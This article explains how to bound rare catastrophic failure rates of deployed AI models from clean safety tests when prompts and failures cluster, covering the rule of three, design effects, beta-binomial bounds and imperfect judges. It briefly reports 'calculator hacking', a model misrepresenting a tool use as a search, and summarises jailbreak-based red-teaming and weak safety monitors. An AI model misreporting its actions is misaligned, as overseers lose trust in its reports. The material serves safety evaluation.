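# Estimating rare catastrophic failure rates of deployed AI models when errors are correlated

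## Rare failures, finite tests and why correlation matters

Before releasing an AI model, a company usually tests it on a few hundred or a few thousand prompts and counts the harmful answers. For the most serious kinds of harm, the count is often zero. The model then answers millions or billions of queries, and someone has to estimate from the test how often it will fail catastrophically. Medicine faced the same problem earlier. Kaur (2026) recalls in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that early drug approvals took the absence of bad reactions in small trials as evidence of safety, and that the thalidomide disaster was one of the results.

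Language models tend to fail on whole groups of similar inputs, and test writers tend to write prompts in such groups, so it is often wrong to treat every test prompt as a separate piece of evidence, as the simplest calculations do.

### The basic terms

A failure is an output or action that meets a stated definition of catastrophic or seriously harmful behaviour. These definitions vary considerably in strictness. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as an AI engineering assistant suggesting an action that creates a doomsday device. Many benchmarks count much milder behaviour as failures.

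The judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides whether an output meets the definition. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers produces a higher failure rate for the same model, as Kaur points out. Asking the same AI judge to rate an answer repeatedly adds little information, because a judge that errs once on an answer tends to err on it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of one answer by one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on the main benchmark.

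Query risk and the failure rate are easy to confuse. Query risk is the probability that one fixed query produces a failure when the model's answer is sampled. A model's output is partly random, so the same query can get thousands of refusals and then one harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls query risk the elicitation probability. The failure rate is the probability that one query drawn from deployment traffic leads to a failure. It equals the average query risk over the deployment distribution, which is the mix of queries the model receives in real use. Reliability engineers call this distribution the operational profile.

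A model can answer a query safely once and still give a harmful answer when sampled again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its likeliest next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

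Published figures do not always make clear which rate they describe. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported four bad prompts out of 328. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Four in 328 is therefore a rate per prompt, and the card does not give enough information to calculate the rate per answer, which is what users experience.

### One in a million, a million times a day

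At a million queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million produces one failure a day on average. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, so about 37% of days have none. In a footnote on this calculation, Angell and colleagues set the chance of at least one failure equal to the expected number, 1. That approximation works only when the expected number is far below 1.

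Real services are bigger than this. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025 (United Nations University, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*). At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million would mean 2,500 failures a day. By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

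Developers can measure failure rates only down to a certain level. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying old conversations with a new model to see how it would behave, and puts the method's limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A service with a million queries a day could have nearly five failures a day and stay below that limit. Anthropic, writing about its model Mythos 5.1, put one kind of unwanted action at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Those actions were not catastrophes, but a rate just below 0.01% would still mean nearly 100 events per million completions.

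A running example makes the methods easier to compare. A developer writes 10,000 test prompts, divided into 100 families of 100. The prompts in a family share a template, topic or source. The developer samples one answer per prompt, and the judge finds no failures. The model is then deployed and receives one million queries a day. Suppose for now that the test prompts are a fair sample of the deployment traffic. This is a generous assumption, but without some assumption linking the two, a test with no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment.

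One day of deployment has a hundred times as many prompts as this test. If the prompts were independent and the true failure rate were one in a million, the test would find no failures 99% of the time. At a rate of one in 10,000, or 100 failures a day in deployment, it would still find none about 37% of the time.

### How failures cluster

Some subjects are hard for nearly every model, so failures cluster by type of input. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on a set of clinical questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half of the models made high-risk errors. On the worst one, all 34 answered wrongly and 33 made a high-risk error. If a developer's test happened to omit questions like these, the model would look much safer in the test than it would be for doctors who asked them. The pattern also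 seems to hold for very reliable models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) studies models with error rates around 0.1% to 0.01%, and its whole method relies on finding the regions of input where failures concentrate.

Test prompts also cluster in families, because people rarely write 10,000 prompts from scratch. They fill in templates, paraphrase, ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into many languages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the last two as examples. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert rules, or about 57 questions per rule. They calculated that these questions carry roughly as much information as 130 independent ones. Real traffic also contains families, for instance when an app sends the same template thousands of times with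 different names.

Failures can also be correlated through the model version. Every copy of a deployed model runs on the same weights, the learned numbers that fix its behaviour, so a flaw introduced in training is in every copy from the day of release. OpenAI describes a mild case in GPT-5.1, which tended to use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI named this "calculator hacking", and it was the only new kind of misalignment the company identified in about 1.3 million conversations across several GPT-5 releases.

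This weakens arguments from track record, though it doesn't invalidate a test of the version that ships, because that test runs on the same weights. Five safe versions in a row give only five observations of how versions turn out, even if they answered billions of queries.

### Intraclass correlation

The usual measure of how alike outcomes within a family are is the intraclass correlation, written ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

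ρ = variance between families / (variance between families + variance within families)

Take ten equally large families with an overall failure rate of 10%. The risk can sit in them in very different ways.

| Underlying risk in the ten families | Variance between | Variance within | ρ | If one prompt fails, chance that another in its family fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten fail 10% of the time | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 10% |
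| Two fail half the time, eight never | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 50% |
| One always fails, nine never | 0.09 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

In the middle row, two families have failure rates 0.4 above the average of 0.1 and eight have rates 0.1 below it, so the variance between families is 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.04. Within the two risky families, failure and success are equally likely, so each outcome has a variance of 0.25. These families make up a fifth of the prompts, so the average variance within families is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

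The last column equals p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. When failures are rare, this is close to ρ, so even a small ρ can mean very strong clustering. If the overall failure rate is one in a million and ρ is 0.1, a prompt from the same family as a known failure fails about one time in ten.

The *DiagnosticIQ* figures correspond to a ρ of about 0.9 for ordinary right and wrong answers, but rare harms may cluster more or less than that. The running example cannot be used to estimate ρ, because in a test with no failures both variances are zero and the formula gives 0/0, so the value has to come from another source.

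### Weaker tests and bigger bursts

Correlation between errors makes a test with no failures weaker evidence that the failure rate is low. It also causes failures in deployment to happen in bursts. People often confuse these two effects.

Suppose the model in the running example is quite dangerous, with a failure rate of one in 1,000, or 1,000 failures a day. If the 10,000 prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.999^10,000, about one in 22,000, so a clean test would all but rule out such a model. Now suppose that ρ is 1, so that each family fails on either all its prompts or none, and one family in 1,000 is bad. The average failure rate is the same, but the test is in effect only 100 independent draws, and the chance of a clean test rises to 0.999^100, about 90%. Real families lie somewhere between these extremes, but Kaur notes that any ρ above zero raises the chance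 of a clean test.

A much safer model might average one failure a day in deployment. If its failures are independent, a day with five or more occurs about once every nine months. If they instead come in bunches of 100, there is one bunch every 100 days on average, and about 99% of days have no failures. Over many years, the total number of failures is about the same in both cases.

An initial period without failures is also much weaker evidence of safety when failures come in bunches. Independent failures averaging one a day would practically never allow 30 days without one. If failures come in bunches of 100 at the same average rate, the first 30 days are failure-free about 74% of the time, and the developer may well take such a month as proof that the model is safe.

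Whether bunched failures are worse than spread-out ones depends on the harm. If a developer could notice the first failure and fix the cause, a hundred failures in one afternoon are much worse than a hundred spread over three months. But if a single failure is already a disaster, bunching at the same average rate makes any given day safer, because the chance of at least one failure falls from 63% to about 1%.

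The weak test and the bursts of failures also need different remedies. The test is weak because its prompts are correlated, so a developer can fix it by writing 10,000 unrelated prompts instead of 100 families. A better test would not prevent the bursts, which come from correlation in the traffic and in the model.

Both patterns appear in *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents operate computers and each task has several checks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 66.7% of individual checks. If its failures were independent, it would have passed every check on 13.8% of tasks, but it did so on 28.7%. Across the models tested, tasks with one to three failed checks were less common than independence predicts, while tasks with none and tasks with four or more were more common. This is partly because some tasks are harder than others. For the top models, though, the excess of joint failures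 remained on easy and intermediate tasks after adjusting for difficulty. These failures are far more common than one in a million, so they show how failures cluster but give little evidence of how strongly very rare failures do.

### Estimates, bounds and forecasts

An estimate is a best guess at the average failure rate. In the running example, the obvious estimate is 0 out of 10,000, but a failure rate of zero is not credible.

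The zero-failure bound is the highest average failure rate still compatible, at a stated confidence, with a test that showed no failures. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that a true rate of about 0.003% would produce at least one failure in 100,000 sampled conversations 95% of the time. If none appears, 0.003% is roughly the 95% bound, provided the conversations are independent.

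A bound on the average failure rate also limits the chance of at least one failure, which cannot exceed the rate times the number of queries, however correlated the failures are. In the running example, a rate below one in 100 million would keep that chance under 1% a day. The bound does very little to limit the size of the worst burst, because a tiny average is compatible with a very rare day on which thousands of queries fail.

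Jones and colleagues forecast several measures of risk for a given stretch of use. One is the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n deployment queries produces a failure when each gets one answer. If the queries have risks q₁ to qₙ, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ). They also forecast the highest query risk among the n queries. Neither measure gives the size of the worst burst of failures. Forecasting that requires knowing how often risky queries arrive together and how many copies of the model will answer them.

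A forecast can be checked directly against what happens, unlike a bound on an unknown rate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper behind OpenAI's replay method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would show calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns. The rate after release was 35.2, which at a million queries a day means 352 cases a day instead of 17. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay environment and the live one.

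## What a test with no failures proves if tests are independent

Assume that the 10,000 test prompts in the running example are independent draws from the deployment traffic and that the judge makes no mistakes. Even with these assumptions, which both favour the developer, the test proves less than most people would guess.

### The rule of three

If the failure rate is p, a test of n prompts finds no failures with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. The zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

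(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

Doctors know this as the rule of three, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with an operation, and advised using it for more than 30 cases. With 13,000 cases, the exact numerator is 2.9954, according to *The First Positive*, so rounding it to 3 hardly matters.

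For the running example, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At a million queries a day, that still allows 300 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 million prompts with no failures, and keeping the chance of any failure under 1% a day would take 300 million. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra prompts than lowering the bound this much. The 3 in the numerator becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%.

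The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate were above 0.03%, a test of this size would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. This does not mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.03%. Nor is 300 failures a day a forecast, since a model that never fails would also pass the test.

### Exact intervals and Bayesian versions

The rule of three is a special case of the interval that Clopper and Pearson described in 1934, which works for any number of failures. The interval's upper limit is the failure rate at which a test would show the observed number of failures or fewer only 5% of the time. With no failures, this gives the equation above, whose exact solution is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With one failure in 10,000 prompts, the limit would rise to about 0.047%, or 470 failures a day.

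Many authors report a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The upper limit after a clean test is then about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, or 370 failures a day in the running example. This choice of interval alone can make two published bounds differ by almost a quarter.

A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it on the test results. The usual choice is a Beta(a, b) distribution, where a and b act roughly like the numbers of failures and successes already seen. After n prompts with no failures, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a, b + n). With the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), almost the same as before. The assessor can say that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.03%, but only because the prior assigned probabilities to the possible rates before the test.

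The limit depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is also commonly used to express ignorance, and it gives a limit of about 1.9/n, or 190 failures a day. The two priors differ even more in their predictions. The deployed model has a 1% chance of no failures on its first day under the uniform prior and about a 10% chance under the Jeffreys prior.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about this conflict, and adds that a cautious 95% bound can backfire when used in a further calculation. *The First Positive* gives the example of a medical test with no false positives in 13,000 cases. Every positive result is correct if the false-positive rate is zero, but only 1.7% are correct if the rate equals the rule-of-three bound. A doctor who used the bound to be careful would dismiss nearly every positive result. Ranking AI models by their bounds can mislead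 in a similar way, because a model tested on 1,000 prompts without a failure gets a bound ten times as high as one tested on 10,000, even if the two are equally safe.

### How much a clean test should change anyone's mind

Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean test if the model is dangerous divided by the probability of a clean test if it is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds of danger by this ratio gives the new odds. A clean test is strong evidence of safety if the ratio is near 0 and no evidence if it is 1.

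In Kaur's main example, a dangerous model fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one fails half as often. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The dangerous model would get through all of them without failing 59% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the dangerous model to the acceptable one, given no failures, is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77, so someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was dangerous would still put it at about 44%. If the acceptable model never failed, the ratio would be 0.59, which is still weak evidence.

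The 10,000 prompts of the running example give much stronger evidence at this failure rate. The ratio falls to 0.007, and a 50% suspicion falls below 1%. But if the dangerous rate is one in 10,000 and the acceptable rate is again half of it, the ratio is 0.61. If the dangerous rate is one in a million, the ratio is 0.995, so a test with no failures barely changes the developer's suspicion.

Kaur turns this into a table of how many clean, independent prompts a developer needs before making a given claim:

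| Claim | Dangerous rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of danger fall 2-fold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A dangerous model passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of danger fall 10-fold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds of danger fall 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The running example supports every claim in the 1-in-1,000 column and none in the 1-in-10,000 column.

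The row a developer needs depends on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. If it would be 100 times as bad, and the prior odds are even, Kaur's rule requires the 100-fold row. Catastrophes would justify a much larger ratio, but the number of prompts grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. A million-fold shift takes three times as many prompts as a 100-fold shift, so the test is large mainly because the failures are rare.

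Kaur also audited eight public test suites. A model that fails on 1 in 100 prompts would have less than a 5% chance of passing any one of them except XSTest, which has only 250 prompts. None of the suites is large enough to do the same for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A model with that rate would still pass the largest, SafetyBench, with 2,100 questions, 12% of the time. Telling two models apart is harder still. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on half as many, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% to 59% across the suites. Raising it to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

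This audit uses only the size of each suite. XSTest measures needless refusals of safe prompts, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so adding more prompts of the same kind would not make either a good test for catastrophic behaviour.

Kaur also finds that when the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, a clean AdvBench run is stronger evidence than a single failure would be, because a model with that rate would be expected to fail several times. Below about 1 in 750, a single failure is stronger evidence, and at 1 in 10,000 it carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean run, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. This compares two models that both sometimes fail. If the requirement is that a model must never fail, one failure shows that it doesn't meet the requirement, whatever the dangerous rate is.

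### Is there a rate below which testing is hopeless?

Kaur argues that below a certain failure rate no feasible benchmark can provide useful evidence of safety. The boundary is

−ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

where N is the largest number of independent prompts that anyone can afford, τ is the likelihood ratio that the test has to reach, and r is the acceptable failure rate as a fraction of the dangerous one. Kaur takes N as 100,000 and both τ and r as 0.5, which puts the boundary at about 1.4 in 100,000. In the running example that is 14 failures a day. With τ = 0.05 and r = 0, the formula turns back into 3/N, the rule of three.

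Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that aircraft software fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions, which is an average of 10 billion hours between failures. If testers ran one copy of software that just met this requirement, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

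Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. For an assessor with no prior opinion, software that has run for some period without failing has a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. Such an assessor must therefore observe a billion failure-free hours to conclude that the software has even odds of completing another billion. Strong prior beliefs can replace some of the testing, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on those beliefs. An assessor who needs even odds of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, must already believe before testing that the software has roughly those odds.

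Such strict requirements can be reasonable because the chance of at least one failure grows with total use. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Language models are in some ways easier to test than flight computers. A flight computer handles about ten inputs a second, so Butler and Finelli's requirement is roughly three failures per million billion inputs. They make an exception for slow systems that can be tested much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing is expected to take only 16 days. A language model is closer to this exception, because a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel. In the running example, bounding the failure rate at one a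 day would take 3 million prompts, which is only three days of ordinary traffic.

Kaur's limit of 100,000 prompts looks low. Angell and colleagues drew more than 3 million answers from each model, and OpenAI's search for new misalignment covered more than a million conversations. Running a model that many times is clearly feasible, although neither collection consists of millions of independent draws from one model's deployment traffic. Kaur's boundary falls tenfold when the budget grows tenfold. The theorem is right for a given budget, but it doesn't show that testing must fail below any particular rate.

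Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, denied having set a hard numerical limit on what testing can show, which depends on the system, the budget and the technology. Other people had credited them with such a limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Computers had become so cheap that very long tests were feasible, and the main doubt was now whether the test set-up was realistic and whether the judge, which they called the "oracle", was right.

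Kaur extends the same argument to red teams, people who try to provoke failures and adapt as they go. A skilled team may learn much more per attempt than it would from a fixed set of prompts, which lowers the boundary. An unsuccessful campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a dangerous rate of 1 in 1,000 if such campaigns succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. These percentages are illustrative, and measuring the real ones requires a reference model known to be dangerous. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts the team sends. Its result helps show whether the model is of the dangerous kind but doesn't estimate how often it will fail in deployment.

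Some regulators have responded to the problem by limiting how reliable anyone may claim a system is. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British guideline for nuclear plants that never allowed safety-critical software to be assigned a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand, so plants also needed separate protection. At that rate, a shutdown system that has to act once a year would fail about once in 10,000 years, while the model in the running example would fail 100 times a day.

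### Certificates for conversations and for single prompts

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applies Clopper–Pearson intervals to language models more formally. Its method, C3LLM, bounds the risk of a whole conversation. The researchers started from 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime. For each goal, they generated 100 related but less harmful questions and linked those that were similar in meaning.

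They then defined several ways of drawing five questions at random. One picks questions freely and sometimes adds a jailbreak, text meant to get round the model's refusals. Others follow the links from question to question, and may force the last one to be close to the harmful goal. An adaptive version tends to move towards the goal after the model answers and away from it after the model refuses. They ran 50 conversations for each goal and each way of drawing, and GPT-4o judged whether the model had given away the harmful information.

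This design makes the conversations independent, because a program draws each one afresh from a known distribution. Questions within a conversation affect one another, but each conversation counts as a single test. With real traffic or prompts that people wrote, independence is only an assumption.

These tests can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than that it is safe. For cybercrime with random questions and jailbreaks, the median interval was 72% to 94% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0 to 7.1% for Amazon's Nova Premier. Any 50 conversations without a failure would give the same 7.1% upper limit. Lowering that limit to 0.03% would take about 12,300 conversations without a failure for each goal and each sampling method. The guarantee also covers only conversations sampled the same way about the same goal. Converting it to failures per day requires knowing how often real users have such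 conversations.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) deals with a single fixed prompt, and so with query risk. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its possible answers therefore form a tree, and the probability of any branch is the product of the probabilities along it. The paper treats an answer that has become harmful as harmful however it continues, so a search can stop there and count the probability of the whole branch.

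Nobody can search the full tree, but adding up the probabilities of the harmful branches found gives a lower bound on the query risk. If the judge is right, this bound is certain, without the 5% chance of error that comes from sampling. To find harmful branches quickly, the search compares the model's internal activity during harmful and harmless answers, and first explores branches where the activity resembles that of harmful answers. If this guidance is poor, the bound is less useful but still valid.

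In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and its responses were checked against a simple list of forbidden terms. At one setting, ordinary sampling found no failures and gave a 95% upper limit of 5.2%. With the same budget of about 1,000 tokens, a tree search proved that the query risk was at least 4 in 10 million. The upper limit is more than 100,000 times this lower limit. The search proved that failure was possible, which sampling had not, but it could not reduce the upper limit.

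That guarantee covers one prompt, one model and one set of sampling settings. The paper leaves distributions of prompts to future work. A developer who wants to show that a deployment is safe needs the upper limit, and both methods still derive it from the number of clean samples.

### When the judge misses failures

So far the judge has been perfect. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags. The standard relation, set out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), is

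flagged rate = s × failure rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − failure rate)

If the judge flags nothing in n answers, the flagged rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. If the judge flags a fraction s of failures (its sensitivity), the flagged rate is at least s times the failure rate, because false alarms can only add flags. The failure rate is therefore below about 3/(s × n). With a sensitivity of 80%, the bound in the running example rises from 300 failures a day to 375.

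Real judges can be much worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions in live use, and found a sensitivity of only about 20%. That would raise the bound to 1,500 failures a day, though this is only a rough indication because the 20% is measured over kinds of failure rather than individual answers. The paper concludes more strongly that a flagged rate of zero gives no bound without independent human data. The formula is consistent with this, since 3/(s × n) has no upper limit if s could be arbitrarily close to zero.

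The usual correction for judge errors, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the relation above for the failure rate:

failure rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (s − false-alarm rate)

The correction for judge errors can give a negative failure rate when the judge flags nothing. With 80% sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, for example, it estimates −0.125%. The estimate is also very noisy when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate's variance grows with the inverse square of sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. Cutting that difference from 0.8 to 0.2 therefore multiplies the variance by 16.

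*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that developers have to estimate a judge's sensitivity from answers that people have labelled. For catastrophic behaviour, there may be few real failures to label. If the judge catches 40 of 50 known failures, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, but at 97.5% confidence the true value could be as low as 66%. Dividing the test's 97.5% bound, 3.7/n, by 66% gives a bound of about 5.6/n, or 560 failures a day, with at least 95% confidence overall. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* reduces this kind of uncertainty by combining the human labels and the judge's ratings with known limits on the judge's performance. Those limits still have to hold for the failures that matter, and a judge that does well on 50 familiar failures may miss an unfamiliar kind every time.

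False alarms make it hard to confirm that a failure rate is low. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit by converting that limit into the flagged rate it would produce. With a limit of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the converted limit is 1.079%. A model that never fails would still have a flagged rate of 1%, so distinguishing it from a model at the limit takes a very large test.

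People can remove false alarms by checking every flagged answer, but they have to read unflagged answers to find the failures the judge missed. If they read 1,000 random unflagged answers and find no failures, the rule of three implies that the failure rate among unflagged answers could still be as high as 0.3%, ten times the bound the developer had hoped to claim.

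## Bounds when test prompts come in families

The 0.03% bound in the running example assumes that prompts fail independently, but prompts in a family tend to pass or fail together. The same clean test can give an upper bound anywhere from 300 to about 30,000 failures a day, depending on how strong that tendency is and how the risk is spread over the families.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians met this problem when they interviewed whole neighbourhoods instead of scattered individuals. Neighbours resemble one another, so the tenth interview in a street adds less information than the first, a loss that Kish quantified in 1965.

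Write v for the variance of a single outcome. The average of n independent outcomes has variance v/n. In a family of m prompts, each outcome also has a covariance of ρv with each of the m − 1 others, so the family's average has variance

(m × v + m(m − 1) × ρv) / m² = (v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The last factor is the design effect. Averaging over independent families of the same size does not change it, so clustering multiplies the variance of the whole test's estimate by the same factor. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision.

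With ρ = 0.1, the design effect in the running example is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 10,000 prompts are equivalent to about 917 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of 0.33%, or 3,300 failures a day. The reduction is smaller when families are smaller. Kaur calculates that with families of 25 and the same ρ, the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal size, compared with 9% here.

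Ignoring the correction makes intervals far too narrow. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, simulated text classifiers tested on 5 to 50 people who each wrote about 30 texts, with a true score of 90% and ρ of about 0.11. Standard 95% intervals that treated the texts as independent contained the true score only about 65% of the time. Correcting for the effective sample size and the small number of people raised this to about 95%. The correction for few clusters reduces the effective sample size by about 2% with 100 families and by a quarter with ten.

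Real families are rarely the same size. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows that using the average size for m, which Anglin considers reasonable, understates the variance when ρ is positive, because large families contain more pairs. Instead, m should be the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. If half the families in the running example had 190 prompts and half had 10, the average would still be 100, but m would be 181, and the bound would rise from 0.33% to 0.57%.

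### Clustered standard errors fail on a clean test

When a test does contain failures, the developer doesn't have to know ρ in advance. Clustered standard errors, which social scientists use, account for the correlation using the test data itself. Evan Miller of Anthropic introduced them to language-model evaluation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. To calculate the standard error, the developer subtracts the overall average from every score, adds up the differences within each family, squares the family totals and sums them, then takes the square root and divides it by n. If scores within a family are positively correlated, their differences add up instead of cancelling, which makes the standard error larger.

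Miller computed clustered standard errors for Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. The square of this ratio, about 3.5, is the design effect, so the 2,500 questions gave as much information as about 700 independent ones, and the within-family correlation ρ was roughly 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

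When a test has no failures, every score equals the average, so the differences from the average add up to zero in every family and the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0. The interval therefore shows no uncertainty in the case where the developer most needs to know how uncertain the result is.

Resampling doesn't help either. The cluster bootstrap draws whole families at random, with replacement, and recalculates the failure rate many times, but if no family contains a failure, every recalculated rate is zero. Anglin avoids this by adding an invented person with one success and one failure to the data before resampling. This works well in simulations with scores near 90%. In the running example, adding an invented family with one failure would give an upper limit of about 0.03%, almost the same as the limit for independent prompts. That limit comes from the invented failure, and the 100 real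 families provide no information about how failures cluster.

Because a clean test can't reveal ρ, the next calculation again assumes a value of 0.1.

### The beta-binomial bound

The design effect concerns variances, while a zero-failure bound depends on the probability of seeing nothing. The beta-binomial model calculates that probability directly. It assigns each family its own risk, drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution, and lets the prompts in the family fail independently at that risk. The average failure rate is p = a/(a + b), and the correlation is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). The probability that all m prompts in a family pass is

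b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next prompt passes, given that all the earlier ones did. Every pass makes it more likely that the family is safe, so later prompts are less informative.

With ρ = 0.1, a + b is 9. When failures are rare, the first prompt in a family counts as one independent prompt, the tenth as half a prompt and the hundredth as about a twelfth. A family of 100 counts as 22.9 independent prompts in total, and the whole test as about 2,290. The bound is then about 0.13%, or 1,300 failures a day.

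If each family passes or fails as a whole, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. This bound holds for any ρ, provided the families are drawn independently from those in deployment. The average share of prompts that fail cannot exceed the chance that a family shows at least one failure, and observing 100 families with no failures bounds that chance at about 3%.

| Assumption about the families | Independent prompts per family of 100 | 95% bound | Failures a day allowed |
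|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts are independent | 100 | 0.03% | 300 |
| ρ = 0.1, beta-binomial | 22.9 | 0.13% | 1,300 |
| ρ = 0.1, design effect | 9.2 | 0.33% | 3,300 |
| Each family passes or fails as a block | 1 | 3% | 30,000 |

### Why the two corrections disagree

The beta-binomial and the design effect use the same ρ and differ by a factor of 2.5. They count the bunches of failures differently.

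Under the beta-binomial with ρ = 0.1, a family of 100 prompts with at least one failure has about 4.4 failures on average. The family of a randomly chosen failure has 10.9 on average, because families with more failures are more likely to be chosen. Whether a test comes out clean depends only on whether any family has a failure, so the correction for a clean test uses 4.4. Dividing 100 by 4.4 gives, up to rounding, the 22.9 independent prompts to which a family is equivalent. The design effect uses 10.9 because families with many failures contribute more to the variance. The two corrections would agree if every family with failures had the same number of them.

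Plant pathologists have long distinguished these quantities. An inspector who examines many leaves on each of several plants and finds no disease has the same problem as the developer. Madden et al. (1996), in *Plant-Disease Incidence*, covered confidence intervals for this case, and Madden and Hughes (1999), in *An effective sample size for predicting plant disease incidence*, defined an effective sample size for it. This is the size at which the independent model has the same chance of zero cases as the clustered model, according to RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language. In the running example, it is 22.9 per family.

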